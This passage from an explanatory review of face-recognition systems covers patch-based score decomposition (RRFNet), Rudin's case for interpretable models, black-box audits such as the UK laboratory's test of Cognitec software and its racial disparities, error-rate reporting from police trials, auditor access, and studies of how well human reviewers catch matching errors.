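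The texts did help with one kind of error. When a photograph showed several people, a justification sometimes revealed that a model had compared the wrong person, and the third model could then overrule it. A human reviewer could also use the text as a clue to check against the picture.

Neither VerLM nor the fusion study tested whether the text reflects the computation behind the verdict. There is reason to doubt that it does in the fusion study, because the sample answer that Estrada-Real and colleagues print gives the score before the justification. Language models write from beginning to end, so the justification could not have helped produce that score. A basic test would be to alter the feature that the text mentions, such as the bridge of the nose, and check whether the score changes, much as Rot and colleagues removed baseball caps to test the cap feature.

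Sony, Jain and Ross (2026), in *MLLM-based Textual Explanations for Face Comparison*, found that the written explanations multimodal language models give often rely on facial features that nobody can verify or that the model has invented, even when the decision is correct. They propose measuring an explanation's strength as evidence with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the text would be if the photographs showed the same person with how probable it would be if they showed two different people. That would be valuable in court, but an explanation could be strong evidence of identity and still misdescribe how the system reached its answer.

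### A score made of smaller scores

Ozturk and colleagues changed the network to provide a breakdown of its score. Their version, RRFNet, cuts each photograph into overlapping patches and processes every patch separately, with the same parameters. It produces an embedding of 512 numbers for each patch and averages these embeddings to get the embedding of the face.

Call the patch embeddings of one photograph **a**₁, **a**₂ and so on, and those of the other **b**₁, **b**₂ and so on. The cosine of two averages is the same as the cosine of two sums, because dividing an arrow by the number of patches does not turn it. Multiplying out the sums gives

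similarity = (sum of every product **a**ᵢ · **b**ⱼ) / (|**a**₁ + **a**₂ + …| × |**b**₁ + **b**₂ + …|)

where the vertical bars mean the length of an arrow. Every patch of one face meets every patch of the other.

Suppose each face has only two patches, eyes and mouth, with two numbers each. In the first photograph the eyes are (3, 0) and the mouth is (0, 4), which add up to (3, 4), an arrow of length 5. In the second the eyes are (4, 1) and the mouth is (0, 2), which add up to (4, 3), also of length 5. The dot products are 12 for the two pairs of eyes, 0 for the first eyes and second mouth, 4 for the first mouth and second eyes, and 8 for the two mouths. Dividing each by 5 × 5, the product of the two lengths, gives its contribution to the score.

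| | Second photograph: eyes | Second photograph: mouth |
|---|---|---|
| First photograph: eyes | 12/25 = 0.48 | 0/25 = 0 |
| First photograph: mouth | 4/25 = 0.16 | 8/25 = 0.32 |

The four shares add up to exactly 0.96, the cosine of (3, 4) and (4, 3), and calculating them doesn't require running the network again. But a sixth of the score comes from comparing one person's mouth with the other's eyes, which would be awkward for a witness to explain to a jury.

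The shares also don't show what the score would be if a patch were missing. Without the first mouth's patch, the first sum would shrink to (3, 0), with a length of 3, and the score would be 12 / (3 × 5) = 0.80. Subtracting both of that patch's shares from the original score gives 0.48 instead. The breakdown accounts exactly for this score but is a poor guide to what the score would be for a different photograph.

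With patches of 28 × 28 pixels, the real network, RRFNet, uses 33 patches, leaving out the corners of the picture, so a score has 33 × 33 = 1,089 terms. Ozturk and colleagues add up the terms by patch to draw a map. With patches of 56 × 56 pixels, there are only five patches and 25 terms. These add up to five totals for each face, about as many as a person can hold in mind.

The terms that compare patches at different positions help the network match faces when the head turns. The nose, for example, moves to another patch. In pairs of a frontal and a profile photograph of one person, only 20.3% of the small patches had their closest match at the same position in the other picture, compared with 46.2% in LFW pairs.

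On the deletion and insertion tests with LFW pairs, RRFNet with small patches scored 0.199 and 0.822, better than xFace on both, and took 0.29 seconds. Networks with built-in explanations do not always score this well. An earlier design, xCos, also gives a score for each region, but it uses the whole photograph to compute each region's numbers. It did well on deletion, at 0.250, but its insertion score of 0.647 was slightly below that of a random ranking.

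### Twenty-eight networks instead of one

Ozturk and colleagues also built a version that compares each patch only with the patch at the same position in the other photograph, so that it doesn't compare eyes with mouths. It multiplies each patch's score by a learned weight and adds up the results. The small patches have 49 positions, and each position needs a network trained for that part of the face. Mirrored positions on the left and right share a network, which reduces the total to 28.

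Each of these has about 56 million parameters, so together they have about 1.57 billion, 24 times as many as the ordinary ArcFace network. The table compares the designs, all trained on the same 4 million photographs. The last column gives the average over seven benchmarks, including tests with difficult lighting and changes in facial hair.

| Design | Parameters (millions) | Terms in the score | Frontal and profile pairs (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
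|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, whole face | 65 | – | 99.27 | 95.09 |
| RRFNet, 28 × 28 patches | 56 | 1,089 | 99.30 | 95.07 |
| RRFNet, 56 × 56 patches | 65 | 25 | 99.37 | 95.46 |
| 28 networks, 28 × 28 patches | about 1,570 | up to 49 | 96.99 | 93.12 |
| 6 networks, 56 × 56 patches | about 390 | up to 9 | 99.10 | 95.18 |

A model's number of parameters doesn't predict how easily its score can be broken into parts. The score from the design with 1.57 billion parameters has at most 49 terms, each comparing the same part of two faces, while the smallest network's score has 1,089. A person could check the 49 terms in a few minutes. An engineer can also learn from the separate networks. On a benchmark where people's beards and moustaches change between photographs, patches from the upper half of the face did better than those from the lower half. That makes sense, but it would be hard to discover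 from 512 unlabelled numbers.

The breakdown gives a similarity for each patch but doesn't explain it. A network with tens of millions of parameters produces that number, and if it is high for the patches around the nose, the reason could be the shape of the nostrils or a shadow. Smaller patches narrow down where the reason lies but don't identify it, and larger patches locate it less precisely. A single patch of 56 × 56 pixels from the middle of the picture, analysed by its own network, gets 99.72% of LFW pairs right, so one term of the sum can contain nearly the whole face-recognition problem.

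### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for designs like these in a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which Ozturk and colleagues cite. She argues that a simplified explanation of a complicated model must differ from it somewhere, because an explanation that always agreed with the model would be the model itself. People who rely on the explanation cannot tell where it is wrong. Rudin also denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate. She concludes that when someone's liberty is at stake, developers should build a model whose reasoning people can follow from the start.

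The experiments on faces mostly support the first part. Guided Backpropagation produced explanations for networks that had learned nothing, Grad-CAM put the evidence in the wrong place, and Gemma generated a persuasive account of a false match. But an explanation can be useful even if it must be wrong somewhere. xFace ranks pixels much better than chance, and deletion tests give at least a rough measure of how far to trust it.

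The usual reply to the second part is that interpretability reduces accuracy, and for years in image recognition it did. BagNet, an earlier network restricted to small patches, averages 91.06% to 92.75% on the same seven benchmarks, well below ArcFace. RRFNet seems to avoid that loss. It beats the ordinary network by 0.37 percentage points with large patches and practically ties with small ones. This is one team's result with its own design, and the benchmarks measure plain accuracy, not false non-matches at the strict thresholds needed to search 12 million mugshots. Training also took 49 to 81 hours instead of 17. Still, the result is evidence against any supplier's claim that a system can't break down its score and remain accurate.

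Faces pose a further difficulty for Rudin's programme. She helped develop ProtoPNet, which classifies an image by comparing its parts with typical examples from the training set. Ozturk and colleagues point out that this works only for categories in the training set, and a face system has to handle people it wasn't trained on. RRFNet avoids the problem by comparing the two photographs with each other.

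Another argument for explanations after the fact is that they may work on systems already in use. A police force can't swap the network inside a product it has bought, but a defence expert might be able to run xFace on it. Zhang and Günther give this flexibility as a main reason why such methods dominate the field. It is a good reason to have them available when someone disputes a match, but it does little to justify buying another opaque system.

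The more serious objection is to the word "interpretable", because nobody has built a face network that is interpretable in the way Bledsoe's 20 distances were. RRFNet divides one opaque comparison into many smaller opaque comparisons and adds up their scores where an examiner can see them. This is an improvement because the examiner can look at the two patches that contributed most and ask whether a shadow or a pair of identical glasses might be responsible. It is unclear whether examiners would do this well. People who could see the workings of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment model were worse at correcting its strangest prediction, and Ozturk and colleagues tested their patch scores on photographs but not with people using them.

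## What can an audit show without reading the parameters?

An auditor can measure how often a face-recognition system is wrong without being able to explain any of its matches. A black-box test needs only photographs, the system's outputs and a reliable record of who is in each photograph, so it works on a secret commercial product as well as on a published network.

### From sampling to report

To test one-to-one verification, the auditor collects photographs of people whose identities are certain and forms two sets of pairs, one in which both photographs show the same person and one in which they show different people. The system scores every pair, and the auditor counts the false non-matches in the first set and the false matches in the second. The auditor needs to report both rates, because a system that rejects every pair makes no false matches.

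The auditor should use the operator's threshold and fix it before seeing any results, since otherwise it is easy to pick the one that makes the results look best. The breakdowns by demographic group and image quality should use the same threshold, because a passport gate doesn't change its setting for each traveller. The developer should never have had the test photographs, because the network may have been trained on them if it did.

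Auditing a gallery search calls for a slightly different design. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, used one in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The Home Office, the interior ministry, had asked it to test the software that searches the Police National Database, which police forces across the UK share. The software was version 5.5 of a product from the German company Cognitec. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the database has about 19 million searchable custody photographs, taken when police detain people, and forces run around 25,000 face searches a month.

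The laboratory had photographs of 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, recruited from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. Some imitated custody photographs, and others were selfies or pictures taken with phones and ordinary cameras. The gallery had about 180,000 real custody photographs of about 116,000 people, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White women and men.

In 3,513 searches, the gallery contained another photograph of the volunteer, and the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of them. In 3,914 other searches, the volunteer was not in the gallery, so any candidate the software returned was wrong. Without a threshold, it would return candidates in practically all of those searches, so the laboratory also reported results at five thresholds.

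| Threshold | Right person returned, when in the gallery (%) | Wrong person returned, when the right one is absent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 32.6 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 13.1 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 2.7 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 |

When the threshold is lowered from 0.90 to 0.70, the system finds about eight more people in every hundred. But it also returns a stranger in about a third of searches for absent people, up from none.

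### Results by ethnic group

The next table breaks the results down by ethnicity and sex. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of searches for absent people that returned a stranger.

| Group | Stranger returned at 0.85 | Stranger returned at 0.80 | Stranger returned at 0.70 | Right person returned at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.0 | 3.0 | 48.0 | 96.9 |
| Asian men | 0.4 | 5.3 | 38.6 | 99.0 |
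| Black women | 1.2 | 9.9 | 71.6 | 90.1 |
| Black men | 0.0 | 0.4 | 26.8 | 83.0 |
| White women | 0.0 | 0.1 | 14.9 | 92.1 |
| White men | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 90.5 |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women who were not in the gallery returned a stranger about 100 times as often as such searches for White women. That ratio is uncertain, because the 0.1% rate for White women has an equally large standard error and must rest on very few searches. But the difference between the ethnic groups is not in doubt, because the laboratory put the probability of getting one that large by chance at under one in 1,000.

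The two kinds of error also affect different groups. At 0.90, the software failed to find Black men more often than any other group, but at 0.80 it rarely returned a stranger for them. A single accuracy figure for Black people would have hidden both facts.

A false match here harms the person in the gallery whom the police may then investigate, not the person in the search photograph. The laboratory therefore estimated who would appear as the top wrong candidate if searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. In the arrest figures it used, White men make up 69% of arrests, Asian men 7% and Black women 1%. At a threshold of 0.70, White men would be 29% of the wrong top candidates, Asian men 27% and Black women 9%. These estimates also depend on the test gallery, which had far more Black women than a gallery built from arrests would.

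The Home Office stated that at the setting police use, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the gallery. It added that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software is more likely to wrongly include people from some groups. In the laboratory's results, the rate of correct returns exceeds 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 and below. If the Home Office was referring to those results, the "limited set of circumstances" includes the setting police ordinarily use.

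### What happened after the test

In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office minister Jones (2026) said that the laboratory shared its first findings with the Home Office in March 2024, ministers learned of the bias that October, and the final report arrived in April 2025. The Home Office published it in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had learned of the problem only a week earlier. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

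Police chiefs had acted on the findings much sooner. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold in late 2024, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council soon lowered the threshold again.

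That drop is hard to interpret because the lost matches included both wrong candidates and suspects the police were looking for. In the laboratory's test, a threshold of 0.90 lost only about 8% of the right people, but the test used much better photographs than a typical security-camera still, and a poor photograph of the right person scores low. Only a test on real police images, with known identities, could separate the useful leads from the wrong candidates. The council's figures don't separate them, so they support neither the forces' complaint nor the claim that the higher threshold lost few useful leads.

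The Home Office bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. The laboratory tested that algorithm too, and the Home Office said police could use it at settings with no significant variation between groups. The police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the bias had harmed anyone. The inspectors could not establish "with certainty" whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests, according to *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, Biometric Update's trade-press account of their November 2026 report. Forces were inconsistent in how they used the searches and kept records, which makes such a link hard to trace. The campaign group Big Brother Watch reads the same report as finding that police still use the old algorithm.

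### NIST's evaluations

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs black-box tests on a far larger scale. Developers send NIST compiled software, which it runs on its own computers using government photographs, such as mugshots and visa pictures. NIST uses the same photographs for every product, so the results are comparable. It doesn't release the photographs to developers, so they can't train on them. The main worry with benchmarks collected from the web is that developers can train on the test images.

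In NIST's searches of 12 million mugshots, the leading algorithms of 2023 returned the correct entry 99.9% of the time. The National Academies attribute the remaining failures to facial injuries and long-term ageing. Kim and colleagues cite a miss rate of 0.13%, or 13 people in every 10,000, for the best systems in a test with visa and border photographs and a gallery of 12.4 million. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in most scenarios of NIST's latest one-to-many evaluation, including the search of 12 million mugshots. This is the supplier's own account, and a police force cannot work out from a ranking how many people the system will miss.

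In NIST's best-known study of demographic groups, published in 2019, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms. They found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. The disparity varied widely between algorithms. Many had high false match rates for East Asian faces, but a number of those developed in China did not.

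Products still differ. Biometric Update's *NSW Police abandons Cognitec’s facial recognition* reports a later round of NIST tests in which a Cognitec algorithm misidentified West Africans almost seven times as often as Europeans. Its highest false match rate was 0.538%, or about one in 186 comparisons between two different West African women aged 65 to 99. An average over all travellers would barely reflect this rate, because few of them belong to that group.

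### How many comparisons are enough?

Suppose a supplier claims a false match rate below one in a million, and an auditor wants to confirm this with 95% confidence. If the true rate were exactly one in a million, the chance of seeing no false match in n independent comparisons would be

(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

The auditor needs this chance to be no more than 5%, so that a system which only just misses the claim would rarely pass by luck. Solving for n gives

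n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 2,996,000.

So the auditor needs about 3 million comparisons with no false matches. If there is one false match, the auditor needs about 4.7 million comparisons for the same level of confidence.

Even a system that meets the claim can fail this test. If its true error rate is one in 2 million, its chance of making no errors in 3 million comparisons is only 22%. At one in 10 million, the chance is 74%. A supplier who wants to pass reliably therefore needs either a product much better than the claim or a larger test.

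An audit can make three million comparisons with a few thousand photographs. With one photograph each, 2,450 people form 2,450 × 2,449 / 2 = 3,000,025 pairs. These pairs are not independent, because each person appears in 2,449 of them, including anyone whose face the network easily confuses with others. Three million pairs with no person in common would require 6 million people. The evidence from 2,450 people is weaker than that, but stronger than if each of them appeared in only one pair.

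The same problem affects the laboratory's false-match rate of 0.0% at a threshold of 0.90. If all 3,914 searches were independent, finding no false matches would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.08% of such searches return a stranger. But the searches involved only 401 people, with several photographs each. If each person counts as one observation, the upper limit rises to about 0.7%. For the 60 Black women in the test, the limit would be about 5%.

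The National Physical Laboratory considers a system equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, and differences are less likely to be significant in a small test. At a setting of 0.85, the old software returned a stranger in 1.2% of searches for Black women and in none for White women, but the laboratory considered the variation at that setting too small to be significant. The same percentages might have been significant in a larger test.

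A rate of one in a million is also less reassuring in a search than at a passport gate. Comparing one photograph with a gallery of 1 million strangers gives a chance of at least one false match of

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63,

or 63%, if the comparisons are independent. The average number of false matches per search is one, but some searches have several and 37% have none.

Gallery size is also why the laboratory's percentages don't carry over directly to the Police National Database, whose gallery is about 105 times as large as the one in the test. At a threshold of 0.80, 2.7% of the test's searches for people absent from the gallery returned a stranger. If the police gallery had the same mix of faces and photograph quality, a search for an absent person would return about three strangers on average.

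### Nine wrong alerts in Western Australia

From June to October 2026, police in Western Australia tried out live face recognition. The system compared faces from cameras on or near a marked police vehicle with a list of people the police wanted to find, and alerted officers when a match score reached the threshold. According to police figures in Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*, the system scanned 905,117 faces in the first three months and produced 209 alerts, eight of which were wrong. The police reported these errors as 0.0009% of the faces scanned, but they were also 3.8% of the alerts.

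The Western Australia Police Force's page *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the final figures for the trial. The system scanned 1,380,882 faces and raised 292 alerts, nine of them wrong. As evidence of high accuracy, the page cites an error rate of 0.00065%, which is the number of wrong alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. As a share of alerts, the error rate is 3.1%.

Both percentages are correct. The smaller one is the chance that a passer-by sets off a wrong alert, which matters to someone deciding whether to walk past the van. The larger one is the chance that an alert is wrong, which matters to an officer about to stop somebody. It is about 4,700 times the smaller one because only about one face in 4,700 set off an alert.

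UK police forces report their results in much the same way. The table also includes figures for Essex, from Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025), and for London's Metropolitan Police, from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

| Police force | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of faces scanned | Share of alerts |
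|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, three months | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| Western Australia, whole trial | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| Essex, October 2023 to February 2025 | 61 | 1 | 0.00026% | 1.6% |
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |

Essex and London had almost the same rate of wrong alerts per face, but an alert in Essex was about three times as likely to be wrong. Essex had only one wrong alert, so the difference could easily be chance. It could also have nothing to do with the software, since the share of alerts that are wrong rises when fewer people on the list walk past, and reaches 100% when none do.

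The Perth Royal Show, a family event where the police used the system three times, comes closer to that situation. The system produced 15 alerts from 223,749 faces there, far fewer per face than in the rest of the trial. If wrong alerts occurred at the trial's average rate, one or two of the 15, about a tenth, would have been wrong.

The false match rate is the share of comparisons that produce a wrong match, so neither percentage measures it, although Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* uses that name for the 0.00065%. The system compared each face with everyone on the list, which had around 4,000 people at the start of the trial according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. That gives roughly 5.5 billion comparisons and a false match rate of about 1.6 in a billion. A list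 ten times as long would have produced about ten times as many wrong alerts from the same crowd.

Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026) quotes Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia, who proposes another denominator, the 122 people arrested. He says the error rate will be known only when they have been to court, and that it would be 50% if half of them were not convicted. That rate would not measure how often the camera misidentifies people, because a court can acquit someone the camera identified correctly, and none of the nine people wrongly flagged was arrested. Rowlings is right, though, that dividing by every face scanned makes almost any system look good.

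All of these results also leave out how many people on the list walked past without an alert. A camera that never raised an alert would have an error rate of zero by either measure. An auditor could measure how often the system misses people by adding volunteers to the list and sending them past the cameras.

A small trial can record no errors even if the system would make many in a larger one. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reports that immigration officers scanned about 7,500 faces at the Welsh port of Holyhead in November 2025 without a wrong alert. By the calculation above, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 2,500. That rate is within the trial's target of one in 1,000, but it would have produced about 550 wrong alerts in the Western Australian trial.

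### What the tests miss

The police in Western Australia cite tests by NIST and the UK's National Physical Laboratory as evidence that their software is accurate. The UK test is probably the laboratory's 2023 test of NeoFace, made by the Japanese company NEC, for the Metropolitan and South Wales forces. According to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* (2025), the test found no statistically significant bias at a threshold of 0.6 or higher, but more false positives at 0.58 and 0.56. These thresholds are on NeoFace's scale, not the Cognitec software's. On their page, the Western Australian police call their threshold conservative but don't give a number, so a reader can't tell which of these results apply.

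Local conditions can matter even more than the threshold. The laboratory's search photographs had about 200 pixels between the eyes and mostly good poses. Police often search with images from security, doorbell or dashboard cameras. The National Academies warn that accuracy falls sharply when the person photographed isn't cooperating or the conditions aren't standard, and that developers rarely train a model on images from the place where it will run. An agency can find out how much this matters only by testing with its own cameras and gallery.

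A test result also applies only to the version of the software tested. When the Home Office published the laboratory's report, Cognitec's current version was 5.9, but the Police National Database still used version 5.5. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* quotes the company as saying that upgrades had improved accuracy and significantly reduced bias. Any such improvements did not help people whose photos were still being searched with version 5.5. Police in New South Wales had used Cognitec software since 2011 without buying its updates, and they switched it off after reports of its errors on African faces. Good results for a supplier's newest version can falsely reassure a force that uses an older one. A force that updates its software needs a new test, because the embeddings and the distribution of scores may have changed.

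A sample of 401 people can easily miss rare failures. The laboratory's volunteers included one pair of identical twins. The software never mistook one for the other, but their comparison scores were in the range typical of two photographs of the same person. The laboratory left those comparisons out of its error rates. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring typical performance, but about 0.4% of births in the United States are identical twins, so a gallery of 19 million photographs is likely to include many. When 28 photographs gave odd results, for instance because a small face in the background had caused a false match, the laboratory also marked the eyes by hand, which a busy operator might not do.

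Field results are even worse at revealing a disparity between groups. Essex Police had only one wrong alert in 383,356 scans, and a single error is too few to compare groups. The low error rate was therefore no evidence against accuracy or bias risks. The force later paused its live deployments after identifying possible risks of both kinds, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

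An audit can measure a disparity without showing its cause. The laboratory showed that searches for Black women who were not in the gallery returned strangers far more often than the same searches for Black men. It had put equal numbers of Black women and Black men in the gallery, so an imbalance there cannot be the reason. The cause could still be lighting, hairstyles, the way the software crops a face, or too few photographs of Black women in the training data. Further black-box tests could narrow this down, for example by comparing results for the same people photographed under different lights. NIST's result for algorithms developed in China is weak evidence that training data is a cause, since those developers probably had more East Asian faces to train on.

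### More than inputs and outputs

Casper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors also need white-box access, which lets them search for failures more effectively and study the model's inner workings. Auditors also need what the paper calls outside-the-box access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Their argument concerns AI in general, and the table applies it to face recognition.

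| What the auditor receives | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Lists of matches | Error rates at the operator's current threshold |
| Scores | Error rates at every threshold from a single run |
| Embeddings | A search for badly served groups that nobody has labelled |
| Parameters | A deliberate search for photographs that cause errors |
| Training photographs | Counts by group, and a check for overlap with the test |
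| Development records | Versions, known faults and the reasons for the chosen threshold |

An auditor needs only embeddings to use a method such as Serna's LatentAlign, which found clusters of similar-looking people with high false match rates, or to obtain the sparse features that Rot and colleagues named. With the parameters, an auditor can also compute gradients and use them to alter a photograph step by step to raise its score with a stranger's. This can reveal a failure that might not turn up in millions of random pairs. But the altered picture may be one that no camera would ever take, so the failure provides little evidence of how often real travellers will have trouble.

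An auditor investigating the disparity in the Police National Database would probably find the training photographs and development records more useful than the parameters. The auditor could count the Black women in the training set and check whether Cognitec's own tests had already shown the disparity. If the count was low, retraining the model with more photographs of Black women would test whether the shortage caused the disparity.

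Suppliers object that deeper access puts trade secrets at risk. Casper and colleagues answer that technical, physical and legal safeguards can limit leaks. For instance, an auditor could work on the supplier's premises and take away only the results. This seems a modest requirement for software that can make someone a suspect. The training photographs show real people, so they would need the same protection anyway.

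The laboratory's test of the Police National Database software needed only photographs, scores and lists of candidates. Other audits of police systems have relied mostly on records about the police. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* describes the regulator's audits of five forces, in which staff read policies, interviewed officers, inspected records and watched demonstrations. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022) gives outsiders a tool for judging whether police use of facial recognition is ethical and legal. Such audits can uncover a missing policy or an unlawful search, but they can't show why a network confuses two faces.

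Researchers can sometimes carry out a white-box audit of a police system without the supplier's consent. In 2018 the police in New South Wales adopted an open-source version of FaceNet for their facial recognition unit and named it NYX. If the force confirmed which copy it runs, researchers could examine the same parameters on their own computers. They would still need the force's threshold, its gallery and a sample of its photographs to find out how often the system is wrong.

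## Can a human reviewer catch the model's mistakes?

An operator can learn from an audit how many mistakes to expect, but not which matches are wrong. To find those, police forces and passport offices usually have a person compare the two photographs and decide whether the software is right. This works only if people notice the network's errors. A network can't explain its decision, and psychologists have found good reasons to doubt that a person can either.

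### Recognising a face without knowing how

Most people can spot a friend across a busy station, but would struggle to describe the friend well enough for a stranger to do the same. Describing a face can even make it harder to recognise. In an experiment by Schooler and Engstler-Schooler, people watched a 30-second video of a bank robbery, and half of them then described the robber. Those who gave a description were worse at picking the robber out of eight photographs. Psychologists call this effect verbal overshadowing, and *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy* cites a meta-analysis and a later large-scale study that both confirmed it. The people affected typically pick the wrong face instead of saying that the robber isn't there.

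Describing a face can make people worse at identifying it later. According to *Remembering Social Events*, most research suggests that this is because describing a face makes people look at faces detail by detail, and they are still doing so when they reach the line-up. Their memory of the face is probably undamaged. Dehon, Vanootighem and Brédart (2013), in *Verbal overshadowing of face memory does occur in children too!*, found the effect in adults and in children as young as seven. They found no link between how accurately people described a face and whether they identified it correctly.

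A reviewer has both photographs on the screen, so memory matters much less. *Let's talk about faces* describes a test closer to that job, in which two people each looked at one photograph and talked to work out whether both showed the same person. They were right 72% of the time, about 10% less often than people who could see both pictures. They did worse only when the pictures showed different people, possibly because when one partner mentioned a feature, the other tended to find it in their own picture too.

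People can describe much of a face in words, but nobody can tell from a person's brain why two faces looked the same to them. The person's own explanation may be no more faithful than the paragraphs VerLM writes.

### What an examiner can put on paper

Forensic facial examiners, who compare photographs for investigations and courts, can spend weeks on a single case. An examiner can write down each feature they compared, such as ear lobes that have the same shape in both photographs or a scar above the eyebrow that appears in only one. A second examiner can check every entry against the photographs, but nobody can check the 512 numbers in an embedding this way. The notes don't prove that those features led to the conclusion, since the examiner may have formed an impression first and looked for support afterwards.

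Examiners can also record how sure they are. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) compared them with super-recognisers, people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. Both groups are very accurate. On a scale from −3 (different people) to +3 (same person), the examiners used every step, while the super-recognisers' answers clustered at the confident ends. The examiners also agreed with each other more. A tentative answer such as +1 is useful to a court, but super-recognisers would seldom give one.

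### Examiners and networks on the same photographs

Comparing unfamiliar faces is hard for most people. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018) cites error rates of up to 20% even with sharp, evenly lit photographs. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), Phillips, Yates and colleagues compared specialists with other people and with software. According to Identity Week's *NIST study shows face recognition experts perform better with AI*, the 184 participants were 87 trained facial examiners, 13 super-recognisers, 53 fingerprint examiners and 31 students. They all judged pairs of photographs, and the researchers also tested four networks built between 2015 and 2017.

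All four networks performed within the human range, and the newest did better than the typical facial examiner. Individuals differed a great deal in every group, and UNSW (2018) reports accuracy from about 50%, which is close to guessing, to 100%. David White, one of the researchers, who works at the Australian university UNSW, called this a problem because courts commonly hear from only one examiner, who could be anywhere in that range.

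Averaging the ratings of several examiners raised accuracy and reduced the differences. Phillips and colleagues report that combining one examiner with the best network worked even better than combining two examiners. If an examiner gives two similar-looking strangers a rating of +1, and the network's score, converted to the same scale, is −3, the average is −1, which is the right answer. If the network had also given +1, the average would also have been wrong. Combining judgements therefore helps only when the two sources make different errors. The improvement shows that examiners and networks use different strategies, but Phillips told NIST that it doesn't explain how the strategies differ.

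Networks have improved since then. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), a research network judged all 78 difficult pairs correctly, while human participants averaged 65.3%. Kim and colleagues mention that one algorithm had already beaten thousands of customs inspectors on straightforward comparisons by 2010. The human reviewer at a passport gate is now usually checking a system that matches faces better than they do.

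### Choosing from a candidate list

Reviewing the results of a gallery search is harder than comparing a single pair of faces. The Australian Passport Office searches its existing passports for the face in each new application, because the same face under another name may mean fraud. Staff then look through the closest candidates. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) recreated this task with real passport photographs in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. An early Cognitec product searched more than a million passports and returned the eight faces most similar to each applicant's. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring candidate with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick the applicant or say the applicant wasn't there.

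| Group | People | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6 |
| Passport staff who check such lists at work | 24 | 48.1 |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1 |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the passport staff, but would have caught no fraud. The staff checked about 60 lists a day at work, yet did no better than untrained people. Individual scores among the passport staff and examiners ranged from 20% to 85%, and years in the job made no difference. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared live people with photo ID and accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs.

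The seven examiners did better mainly because they picked the wrong face less often; they missed the right one about as often as everyone else. That skill is useful in a criminal investigation, where picking the wrong face makes the wrong person a suspect. But seven people are too few to show whether training or natural talent made the difference, and White and colleagues point out that nobody had yet validated the existing training guidelines. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023) reports that seven super-recognisers scored 76% on the same kind of test, but the difference from the examiners' 69% could easily be chance.

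The task was hard partly because the adult applicants' older photographs were almost ten years old on average. The age of the photographs can't explain the errors on lists where the applicant was missing. White and colleagues attribute those errors to the software, which can search a million faces for eight that look alike, whereas researchers in older line-up experiments picked look-alikes by hand from small collections. A larger gallery gives the software closer look-alikes to choose from, which makes the reviewer's job harder.

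The Cognitec product put the right person in the top eight about 90% of the time in a test with 1.6 million mugshots. The best current systems miss far fewer people, even in much larger galleries, so a reviewer today is much more likely to have the right face on the list if it is in the gallery. When it isn't, better software still returns strangers, who may well be closer look-alikes than the ones White and colleagues' participants saw. The real job also differs from the experiment in that perhaps one passport application in 400 is fraudulent, and people tend to miss things they rarely see.

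### Seeing the software's answer first

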